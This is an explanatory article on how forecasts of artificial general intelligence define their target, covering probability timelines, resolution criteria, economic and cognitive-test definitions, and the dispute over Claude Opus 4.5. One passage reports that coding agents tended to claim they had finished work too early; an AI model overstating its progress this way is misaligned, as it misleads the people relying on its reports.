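# How forecasts of artificial general intelligence define their target and tie it to checkable milestones

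## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Writers differ on how wide the range must be and on which humans set the level, and forecasts of its arrival differ even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, summarises forecasts as of early 2026. Prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, some heads of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, and the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047. These dates are hard to compare because they do not all refer to the same event, and they are hard to check because many come with no test of whether the event has happened.

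Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud meant machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person. Gubrud's examples included running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious.

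The term spread through Shane Legg, an AI researcher who coined it again. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, reports that he did so in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers the date as "2002 or so". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, and Legg's suggestion was the best that friends sent in. The book described AGI as AI with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones.

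Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence by which people a machine could replace, and Goertzel and Pennachin defined it by what a machine could learn. Both kinds of definition are still in use. Neither early version sets a threshold that an observer could check, because readers must decide for themselves what "essentially any phase" and "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding mean.

### Timelines as probability curves

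A *timeline*, in this field, is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Its most useful form is a cumulative curve, which gives for each year the probability that the event has happened by then. Such a curve never falls, and it need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may leave some probability for "never". Take an invented forecaster writing at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | Probability that AGI has arrived |
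|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2045 | 75% |
| 2070 | 90% |

The *median date* is 2034, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving. The spread matters as much as the median. The middle 80% of the probability runs from 2028 to 2070, so "AGI in 2034" would be a poor summary of the forecast, and the forecast would not be refuted if AGI didn't arrive that year. The curve climbs fastest in 2029 and 2030, by about 7.5 percentage points a year, so the most likely single year (the mode) is well before the median. Such lopsided curves are common because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late.

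*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, shows that newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. The project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The year in the title was the mode, or most likely year. The median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was then 2028, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. Reporters who measured from 2027 found a delay of nearly four years, and some wrote as though the group had originally been confident of 2027. The group has since revised its dates again, but the same confusion can arise with any forecast that has a long tail.

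### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

The forecast "AGI by 2030" has no probability and no test for whether AGI exists. Its date is also ambiguous, because "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The date and probability are easy to specify, as in "There is a 25% chance that AGI will exist on 31 December 2030." Replacing the word "AGI" is harder. It requires *operationalisation*, which means turning a loose concept into conditions that someone can observe. The written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened are the *resolution criteria*.

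**Which system.** A modern AI product is a model plus instructions, tools and sometimes other models it can call on. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole package, since that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that the same model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. The forecast must also say whether a system counts before the company that made it releases it. Here "AGI" becomes "an AI system with its built-in tools, released or not".

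**Which tasks.** OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open both which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". A forecast should specify whether physical work counts and how long the tasks take. The essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-second AGI needs to recognise objects and answer trivia questions, which falls far short of doing work that takes an expert a month. The tasks should also be secret, because a system may have seen published tasks and their answers in training. The sentence therefore now includes "at least 450 of 500 sealed tasks from 50 occupations that people can do entirely by computer, each taking a professional between an hour and a week".

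A forecast that compares a system with humans must specify which humans. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing it with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools. That standard is sensible for general abilities but far too low for drafting a contract, which most adults cannot do. Other forecasters use the best professionals in each field, and a system might meet one standard years before the other. An intermediate standard is "as well as the median professional with five years' experience".

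A forecast must specify the cost and reliability at which a system has to perform its tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Under the terms Marcus published, a task counts as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A system that expensive could settle a scientific question and still cost too much to replace an accountant.

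The required reliability changes the result just as much, since an AI system may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* extended one measured trend to the end of 2026. The extrapolation gave software tasks of 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but three hours at 80%. The forecast now needs the words "in nine attempts out of ten, for less than the professional's pay".

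A forecast must specify how much human help the system may receive. Someone who divides up a job, catches the errors and restarts the program is doing part of the job. Ten person-weeks of such help is acceptable in the Marcus–Brundage bet, which is about technical feasibility, but it would undermine a forecast about replacing workers. That kind of forecast should include the condition "with no human help after the instructions".

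A forecast must specify **who judges** whether AGI has arrived. It needs judges whose income does not depend on the answer, a deadline for their verdict and a rule for missing evidence. The verdict can be worth a great deal of money, since Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on when AGI arrived. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. That arrangement lasted only until the clause ended in April 2026, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who has collected the successive statements.

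Put together, the three words have become this:

> There is a 25% chance that some AI system that exists on 31 December 2030, released or not, will pass the following test with its built-in tools. The system must complete at least 450 of 500 sealed tasks, each of which takes a professional between an hour and a week. The tasks are drawn from 50 occupations that people can do entirely by computer. To complete a task, the system must match the median professional with five years' experience, given the same instructions and tools, in at least nine attempts out of ten. Each attempt must cost less than the professional's pay and involve no human help after the instructions. Three examiners with no financial stake in AI will run the test and publish the result by 30 June 2031. If no developer submits a system, the test counts as not passed.

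The numbers are arbitrary, but stating them lets two people who disagree bet on the outcome, and neither can change the threshold afterwards.

This test leaves out robots, projects that take months, and learning a job over years, so a system could pass it and still fall short of what many people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this is a general problem with prediction platforms, whose concrete criteria make the target narrower and easier to hit, so that the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. A test can also be too strict. If the system had to complete all 500 tasks, the date would depend on the few hardest, which might matter little to anyone. The last rule creates a gap between having such a system and passing the test, because a company could keep its system from the examiners. For planning, some forecasters therefore prefer a vaguer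 target that is closer to what they care about, such as AI that doubles the pace of technological progress, and accept that people will argue about the exact year.

Making a forecast checkable is harder when someone else wrote it. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make this checkable. It inferred that such a system could do AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people do, and automate most remote office work. If AI is obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

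Redwood also had to guess the probability Anthropic assigned to its forecast, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% and the company's phrase "pretty well on track" suggests less. It settled on about 50% for Anthropic and gave 6% as its own estimate. So that the forecast could be checked before 2027, Redwood worked backwards to earlier *milestones*, meaning stated capabilities whose arrival can be dated. It estimated that, on Anthropic's view, AI should succeed at most engineering tasks that take a day by March 2026, and at most of those that take many months by September. All of this is Redwood's reading, and it invited corrections. A forecaster who never accepted such a rewritten forecast can still object that it tests a different claim.

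### Capability, deployment and social change

Even a well-written test for AGI dates only one kind of event. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often run together:

- *Capability existence*: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- *Operational deployment*: widely used products or workflows include that ability, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
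- *Societal transformation onset*: AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so they can give very different dates and both be right. Suppose a computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labour impact until 2045". A company's system passes the test above in late 2030. The company spends a year on safety checks and begins selling the system in 2032. Hospitals and banks then need years to rewrite their procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes, and employment figures show no large effect until 2046.

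Such a gap is plausible given the history of electrification. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The same delay after 2032 would put the effect of AGI between 2052 and 2072, and the economist's 2045 would look early. But software spreads faster than electric motors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm around one. A capable enough system might also help with its own deployment.

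So the two forecasts are compatible, but anyone who accepts both must also accept a gap of about fifteen years between a machine that can do most computer work and a visible change in employment. Many people who expect AGI soon would reject that. Once the stages are separated, the remaining disagreement is about how fast economies absorb new technology rather than about definitions.

A RAND literature review similarly concludes that differing definitions and targets explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but that substantial disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information. This is a judgement, and the review does not measure how much each cause contributes. Language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers checked. Still, the review cites good evidence for the remaining disagreement. In a 2025 survey, experts gave the probability that AI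 would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. The question did not depend on the meaning of "general intelligence", so the spread reflects different expectations about AI. For AGI itself, the review traces the remaining dispute to three questions: whether larger versions of current systems will suffice, how quickly the economy will absorb them, and how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research.

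How people define AGI can also change what they want done about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis scenario, from exercises that RAND ran in 2024, in which participants advised an imaginary US president. Participants first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, having crossed a performance threshold that it said was AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

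These exercises were discussions, not controlled experiments, and they cannot isolate the effect of the definition because participants also disagreed about how dangerous AI itself is. Those who feared it most were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Without an agreed test, participants had to decide for themselves whether the company's claim was true, as a government would have to.

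## Definitions based on human work and economic effect

Many forecasters define AGI by the work it could take over from people. Work is a convenient measure because employers already divide it into jobs and set a wage for each, so forecasters don't have to define intelligence first. The definitions below are ordered only roughly from weaker to stronger, because several tighten one condition while relaxing another.

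### From most work to every task

OpenAI's definition of AGI, which the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence quotes in full, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This excludes systems that only match human performance and systems that a person has to steer. Other versions are weaker. Sarma and colleagues describe systems that do such work "at or above human level", which allows equal performance and leaves out autonomy. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) gives the usual meaning of AGI as programs that "match or exceed human capabilities at most economically valuable tasks". The change from "work" to "tasks" matters because a system may do most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to hold the job.

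The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) in a survey of experts published in 2016. Sarma and colleagues report their definition as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". Under this definition, the machine only has to match the typical human, and its cost does not matter. The definition does not say whether the "typical human" is a typical member of the public or of the profession. For a job such as flying an airliner, only the second is a useful standard.

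AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the same name for a much harder target. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Under this definition, HLMI has not arrived if there is even one other task that machines cannot do both better and more cheaply than people.

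The same survey asked other respondents about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply than people. This wording requires only that the machines be possible, although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it might come sooner because the machines need not have been built yet. The median forecast for FAOL was nevertheless about seventy years later than for HLMI, which suggests that many respondents did not take the two definitions literally.

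Neither of the AI Impacts definitions requires a single general system. A separate machine for each occupation would satisfy both, although few people would call such a collection artificial general intelligence.

### Two definitions called HLMI

When experts are said to expect "HLMI" by some year, readers need to check which definition the experts used, because a system could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition decades before it met the AI Impacts one. Müller and Bostrom's definition allows failure in almost half of all professions and sets no limit on cost, whereas the AI Impacts definition allows no failures and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

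Even specialists can confuse the two definitions. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues correctly describe the recent survey's HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task. But in their methods chapter, they apply Müller and Bostrom's wording, machines as good as a typical human at most professions, to that survey's median date of 2047. The AI researchers surveyed gave that date for the much more demanding definition, and would presumably have given an earlier year for the easier one.

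### Experts and revolutions

*Top-human-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) sets a higher human standard but covers a narrower range of work. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in 2024, and the AI Futures Project has since adopted it. A TED-AI is at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include adapting to new situations and learning new skills, so a system that had memorised every profession but could not learn a new one would not qualify. With adequate resources, a TED-AI could automate almost all cognitive work that people can do remotely.

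Sarma and colleagues call this a higher bar than HLMI because it compares AI with experts rather than typical practitioners. It is higher than Müller and Bostrom's version of HLMI, at least for cognitive work, but not clearly higher than the AI Impacts version, which also covers every physical task, including plumbing and surgery. A company could have a TED-AI but no robot that can do basic physical tasks such as changing a bed.

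Holden Karnofsky introduced the term *transformative AI* in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not on how it compares with a person. In principle, many narrow systems could meet it together, and a very capable system that nobody used would not.

Forecasters often measure AI's economic effect by whether growth accelerates tenfold. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three years. Other forecasters use the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. Milder measures include whether AI ranks as a "technology of the century".

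AI could automate all cognitive labour without bringing annual growth close to 30%. Imagine an economy in which half of all working hours go to cognitive tasks and half to physical ones, and every product needs both in equal measure. AI takes over all the cognitive tasks at no cost, and the people who did them move to physical work. That doubles the physical workforce, and so doubles output. If the change takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth over that period, after which the boost ends. Many economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the real economy has bottlenecks like this one, so a forecaster who switches between automation and growth as measures is assuming an answer to that question.

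| Definition | Range of work | Human baseline | Cost condition | Physical work | Deployment required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans"; AI must be better | None | Not excluded | Not stated |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human; a tie is enough | None | Included where a profession needs it | No |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Every task | Human workers; AI must be better | Cheaper than the workers | Included | No |
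| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers; AI must be better | Cheaper than the workers | Included | No |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Best professionals; a tie is enough | None | Excluded | No |
| Transformative AI | Any | None | None | Matters only through its effects | Yes, in practice |

### What "most" counts

"Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages. An invented town of ten workers shows how far apart these can be. Each worker's job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, so each task accounts for a tenth of the worker's pay. An AI system is better than the worker at some of the tasks:

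| Job | Yearly pay | Tasks the system does better, out of ten | Pay for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | $30,000 | 10 | $30,000 |
| Call-centre agent | $30,000 | 9 | $27,000 |
| Translator | $40,000 | 9 | $36,000 |
| Bookkeeper | $40,000 | 9 | $36,000 |
| Copywriter | $40,000 | 8 | $32,000 |
| Paralegal | $50,000 | 8 | $40,000 |
| Electrician | $70,000 | 1 | $7,000 |
| Nurse | $80,000 | 2 | $16,000 |
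| Surgeon | $400,000 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Chief executive | $420,000 | 2 | $84,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,200,000** | **59 of 100** | **$348,000** |

The system does 59% of the tasks better than people, but those tasks earn 29% of the wages, so it passes if "most" is measured by tasks but not if it is measured by wages. It can do only one complete job, the data-entry clerk's, so it falls far short of Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions".

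Counting hours gives the same 59% as counting tasks only because every task here takes equally long. If the tasks that the system cannot do took twice as long as the others, it would cover 42% of the hours and fail. The task count also depends on how finely someone describes each job. If an analyst split each of the surgeon's ten tasks into four, the system would do 62 of the town's 130 tasks, or 48%, and would fail even though neither it nor the surgeon had changed.

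A forecaster must also choose whether to measure AI against the economy before or after it adopts AI. Suppose the town adopts the system, and competition pushes the price of those 59 tasks down to almost nothing. The town now pays wages only for the other 41 tasks, so the system does almost none of the economically valuable work in the new economy. If people keep moving into work that AI cannot yet do, AI might never meet a definition based on the economy at the time of measurement, however much it improves.

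Fixing the list of work at an early date creates the opposite problem, a definition that is too easy to meet. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines now do most of what they did. Measured against the jobs of 1800, farm machinery goes a long way towards outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and only the requirement of autonomy rules it out as AGI. A forecast therefore needs a list of jobs from a stated date, recent enough that people still care about those jobs.

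AI Impacts replaces "most" with "every", so readers don't have to weigh one task against another, but they still have to decide which workers' wages to compare with the machine's cost. A system that does an hour's work for $12 is cheaper than a worker who earns $30 an hour but more expensive than one who earns $5, so it could qualify in one country and not in another. The definition of FAOL also sets no limit on how long it could take to build the machines, whereas for 39 narrower tasks in its survey, AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year.

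"Virtually all" in the definition of TED-AI could mean 95% of cognitive tasks or 99.9%, and the last few per cent may take years. With transformative AI, the difficulty is establishing cause. If growth speeds up while AI, cheap energy and a recovery from recession all contribute, someone has to judge whether AI was responsible.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

These ambiguities came up in an argument at the turn of 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and many programmers were running it in Claude Code, software that lets the model operate a computer. In the last days of the year, according to RealClearBooks, some technology commentators on X came to agree that AGI had arrived. They reasoned that a system able to do complex programming with little supervision might soon do any work that people do on a computer.

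Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the White House in 2025, made a similar case in Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*. Within a month, Ball had used coding agents (language models with the software they need to operate a computer) to automate invoices, replicate three machine-learning papers and build a model that predicts American corn yields. Another agent collected and analysed proposed state laws on AI. Ball argued that an agent that can write programs and type commands is useful far beyond programming. Ball called coding agents "infant AGI" and concluded that they had become reliable enough to meet "some definitions" of AGI, although "the world is mostly unchanged".

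That claim is modest, since some definitions are easy to meet. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *Self-sufficient AI* that Ball also made a stronger claim, that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra, an AI forecaster, disagreed because people can do useful cognitive work that the model could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Agents also lagged behind people at learning on the job and at using long-term memory flexibly. Cotra thought this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts on tasks done in one go, and that better software around the model would not fully close the gap.

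Part of this disagreement was about facts that anyone can check, for example by giving a model a vending business and looking at the accounts after a few months, or by testing whether it does a job better in its tenth week than in its first. How much supervision the agents needed was also a factual question, but programmers using the same tool gave conflicting reports. Some had stopped reading the code it wrote, while others had to split their projects into small pieces and repair the results. Ball's own essay contains evidence for the sceptics. The agents tended to say they had finished too early, so Ball had them first write detailed plans with ways to verify each feature.

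The rest of the disagreement was about what the definition's words mean. Ball and Cotra could have agreed on every success and failure of Opus 4.5 and still disagreed about whether a system that needs such planning is "highly autonomous", or whether "work" means separate assignments or a job held for months. If "most economically valuable work" includes physical labour, a model without a robot is at a serious disadvantage, yet the argument was almost entirely about computer work. Nobody had measured what share of the economy's work the model did better than people, whether by tasks, hours or wages.

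On the full wording of OpenAI's definition, Cotra had the better case. A list of impressive projects shows that a system is versatile but is not evidence about most of the economy, and Ball's precautions fit badly with high autonomy. Cotra did not think the verdict mattered much, though, and called the dispute "not the most interesting fight". Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because it so easily loses its force, and proposed a more concrete target, a population of AI systems that could sustain itself without people.

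The factual objections go out of date quickly. Less than a year later, newer models had restarted the same argument. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with major advances in using computers and learning quickly, but found no public evidence that it was superior at most economically valuable work. In November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, on a definition that requires it to match the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers.

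Mollick acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. The model's remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors, and Mollick found them harder to describe. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd likewise calls current AI impressively general but not yet AGI. As models improve, people will argue less about what they can do and more about whether AGI means doing tasks or holding jobs.

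### The case for and against economic definitions

The main argument for defining AGI by work is that most policy concerns work. A finance ministry needs to know whether wages, tax revenue and employment will change, and a score on a reasoning test is little help in predicting that. Economic evidence is also hard to fake. A developer can train a model to do well on a published test, but firms are unlikely to keep paying for a system that fails at the job. People who disagree about whether machines can think can also still agree that a machine has taken over a company's payroll work.

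The main argument against economic definitions is that their evidence mixes capability with adoption. The same medical AI might reduce doctors' employment in one country but not in another that requires a doctor to sign every prescription. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL avoid this problem because they depend on what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted. But this makes them hard to verify, because nobody can observe that machines could do every job more cheaply than people until someone has built and priced those machines.

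Cotra defends targets that depend on deployment. Cotra argues that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies and chip manufacturers will race to automate themselves, so adoption within that industry should lag capability by at most a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay has a real disagreement with Cotra about the future, and a good target should make that disagreement clear. The argument is strongest for the AI industry, where rules are light and companies are keen to automate. It is weaker for hospitals, courts and schools, which a definition based on most of the economy has to include.

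Defining AGI by its economic effect also delays confirmation that it has arrived. Statisticians publish growth figures after the event and then revise them, and one year of fast growth may only be a rebound from a recession. Several years of 30% growth would leave little doubt, but by then the economy would have more than doubled, and it would be too late for policies meant to prepare for the change. Some regulators instead use inputs they can observe early, such as the computing power used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds crude, since the same computing power can produce models of very different ability and developers can stay just below a limit.

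The delay matters more for some policies than for others. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour and education policy can follow economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Safety and security policy must be in place earlier, because a system might help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen well before it could do most jobs. Several AI companies therefore tie extra safeguards to specific dangerous abilities rather than to AGI. A law on unemployment insurance may not need to define AGI either, since it can refer directly to unemployment.

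## Definitions based on intelligence and cognitive tests

Other researchers define AGI by intelligence itself. Such a definition appeals to forecasters because a laboratory could test a system as soon as it exists, without waiting for employers to adopt it. But researchers must first agree on what intelligence is and on how to measure it in something that isn't human.

### Universal intelligence

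Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the most general definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected about seventy existing definitions of intelligence, and they condensed these into one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula makes the idea exact:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

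- π is the agent, meaning any system that chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from it.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in one environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
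- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes complicated environments count for less. Suppose the shortest program for a simple game has 10 bits and the shortest for a more complicated game has 20. Perfect play adds 1/1,024 to the agent's score in the simple game and about a millionth in the complicated one. The weights have to shrink because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

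Nobody can compute Υ exactly. A researcher would have to know what every shorter program does to be sure that a 20-bit program is the shortest for its game, and some of those shorter programs never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will stop. Researchers can estimate Υ from a sample of environments, but the estimate depends on which environments they sample.

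The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language gives the agent a score close to the maximum. The formula doesn't specify a human-level score, so it ranks agents without setting a threshold for AGI.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or hand-written rules. A program built this way can play excellent chess but be unable to learn draughts. Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this measure, a system is more intelligent if it can learn tasks unlike those it has met before with little built-in knowledge and practice.

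If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Chollet's formal version also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's. The paper therefore included a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which has since grown into a series of benchmarks.

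Chollet's definition can give very different dates from one based on work. A system trained on each of the thousand most common office jobs would satisfy many economic definitions even if it was still slow to learn new skills. Chollet's definition suits the question of whether AI will cope with problems that nobody prepared it for, not the question of when office jobs will be automated.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

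*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with separate scales for performance, generality and autonomy. The performance scale compares a system with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
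| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Generality has two categories, narrow and general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. The autonomy scale describes how people use the system, from a tool through a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to an agent that acts by itself. Autonomy is rated separately from performance, so a very capable system keeps its performance level even if a hospital uses it only as a consultant.

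Morris and colleagues classified the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports this correctly and adds that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead says the framework classifies current systems as competent *narrow* AI. The confusion is understandable, since a model can be competent at short essays but only emerging at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues did not list tasks that would settle such cases.

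Burnell and colleagues addressed that problem in 2026 with a follow-up framework that divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

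The protocol from Burnell and colleagues has three steps. Examiners give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using secret, independently audited questions. They give the same tasks to a large sample of adults. Then they plot a profile of the percentage of adults the system outperformed on each faculty. They don't average the ten results. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably fail at some things most people can do.

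Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would do so. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real figure is higher. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of faculties, it would be one in eleven. A forecaster who calls this standard "average human ability" is therefore understating its difficulty.

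Forecasters cannot yet use the framework to resolve a forecast. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical, and they find large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind is working with academics on new tests.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores real models against that definition. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests whose scores rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities below it and, according to *A minimal dynamical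 model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten domains from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure mental abilities rather than sensors and limbs.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
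| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's score is the sum of smaller scores. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's mental states are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. This is close to what Chollet considers the essence of intelligence, but it counts for one point in a hundred, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

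The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, several generations behind those now on sale. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relied on the original scores. Anyone can publish a new score, since people can mark the framework's tasks by hand, but two markers may disagree.

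Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. Their example is a system with a score of 90% and nothing for long-term memory storage. Compare it with a system that scores nine in every domain:

| | Nine domains | Memory storage | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 out of 10 each | 0 out of 10 | 90% | 0% |
| System B | 9 out of 10 each | 9 out of 10 | 90% | 90% |

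System A would forget each day's work by the next morning, so an employer would have to brief it again every day. The average of its ten scores does not show this weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. That is harsh, but it fits the idea that a system lacking even one essential ability is not general.

The score also depends on how the domains are weighted. If memory storage made up 20% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51%. Leaving out memory storage would raise the score to 63%.

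Averages are particularly risky to extrapolate. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line at that pace reaches 100% in early 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve over that period, so the same extrapolation for those three domains never reaches the maximum score. The date therefore depends on whether researchers solve a few specific problems, and the average contains almost no information about them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, as Burnell and colleagues do.

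### Should machines take human tests?

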